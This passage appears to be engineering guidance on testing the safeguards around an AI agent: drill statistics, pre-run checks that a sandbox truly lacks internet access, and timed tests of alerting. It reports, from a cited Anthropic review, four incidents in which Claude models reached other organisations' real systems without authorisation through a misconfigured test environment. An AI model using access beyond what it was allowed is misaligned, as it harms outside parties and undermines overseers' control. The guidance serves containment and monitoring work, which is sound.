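One drill is usually enough to find a fault that occurs every time, such as the verdict that starts as "allowed". Faults that depend on timing are harder to rule out. If 20 drills all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 successes in a row, which is practical only if software runs the drills.

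Teams should also test the barriers they assume are working. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and connected to the internet. A harness can check for this before each run by trying to connect to an outside address that should be unreachable. If the connection succeeds, the harness should not start the agent.

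The fourth of those incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search of about 141,000 records had missed some runs that had internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. Searching old records is a slow way to discover a failure, so the migration team should also measure how quickly it notices one. An engineer could send a harmless email from the agent's account to an address that isn't on the customer list, without warning the people on call, and time their response. If nobody has responded by the next day, the real mailing should wait until the team has fixed the alert.
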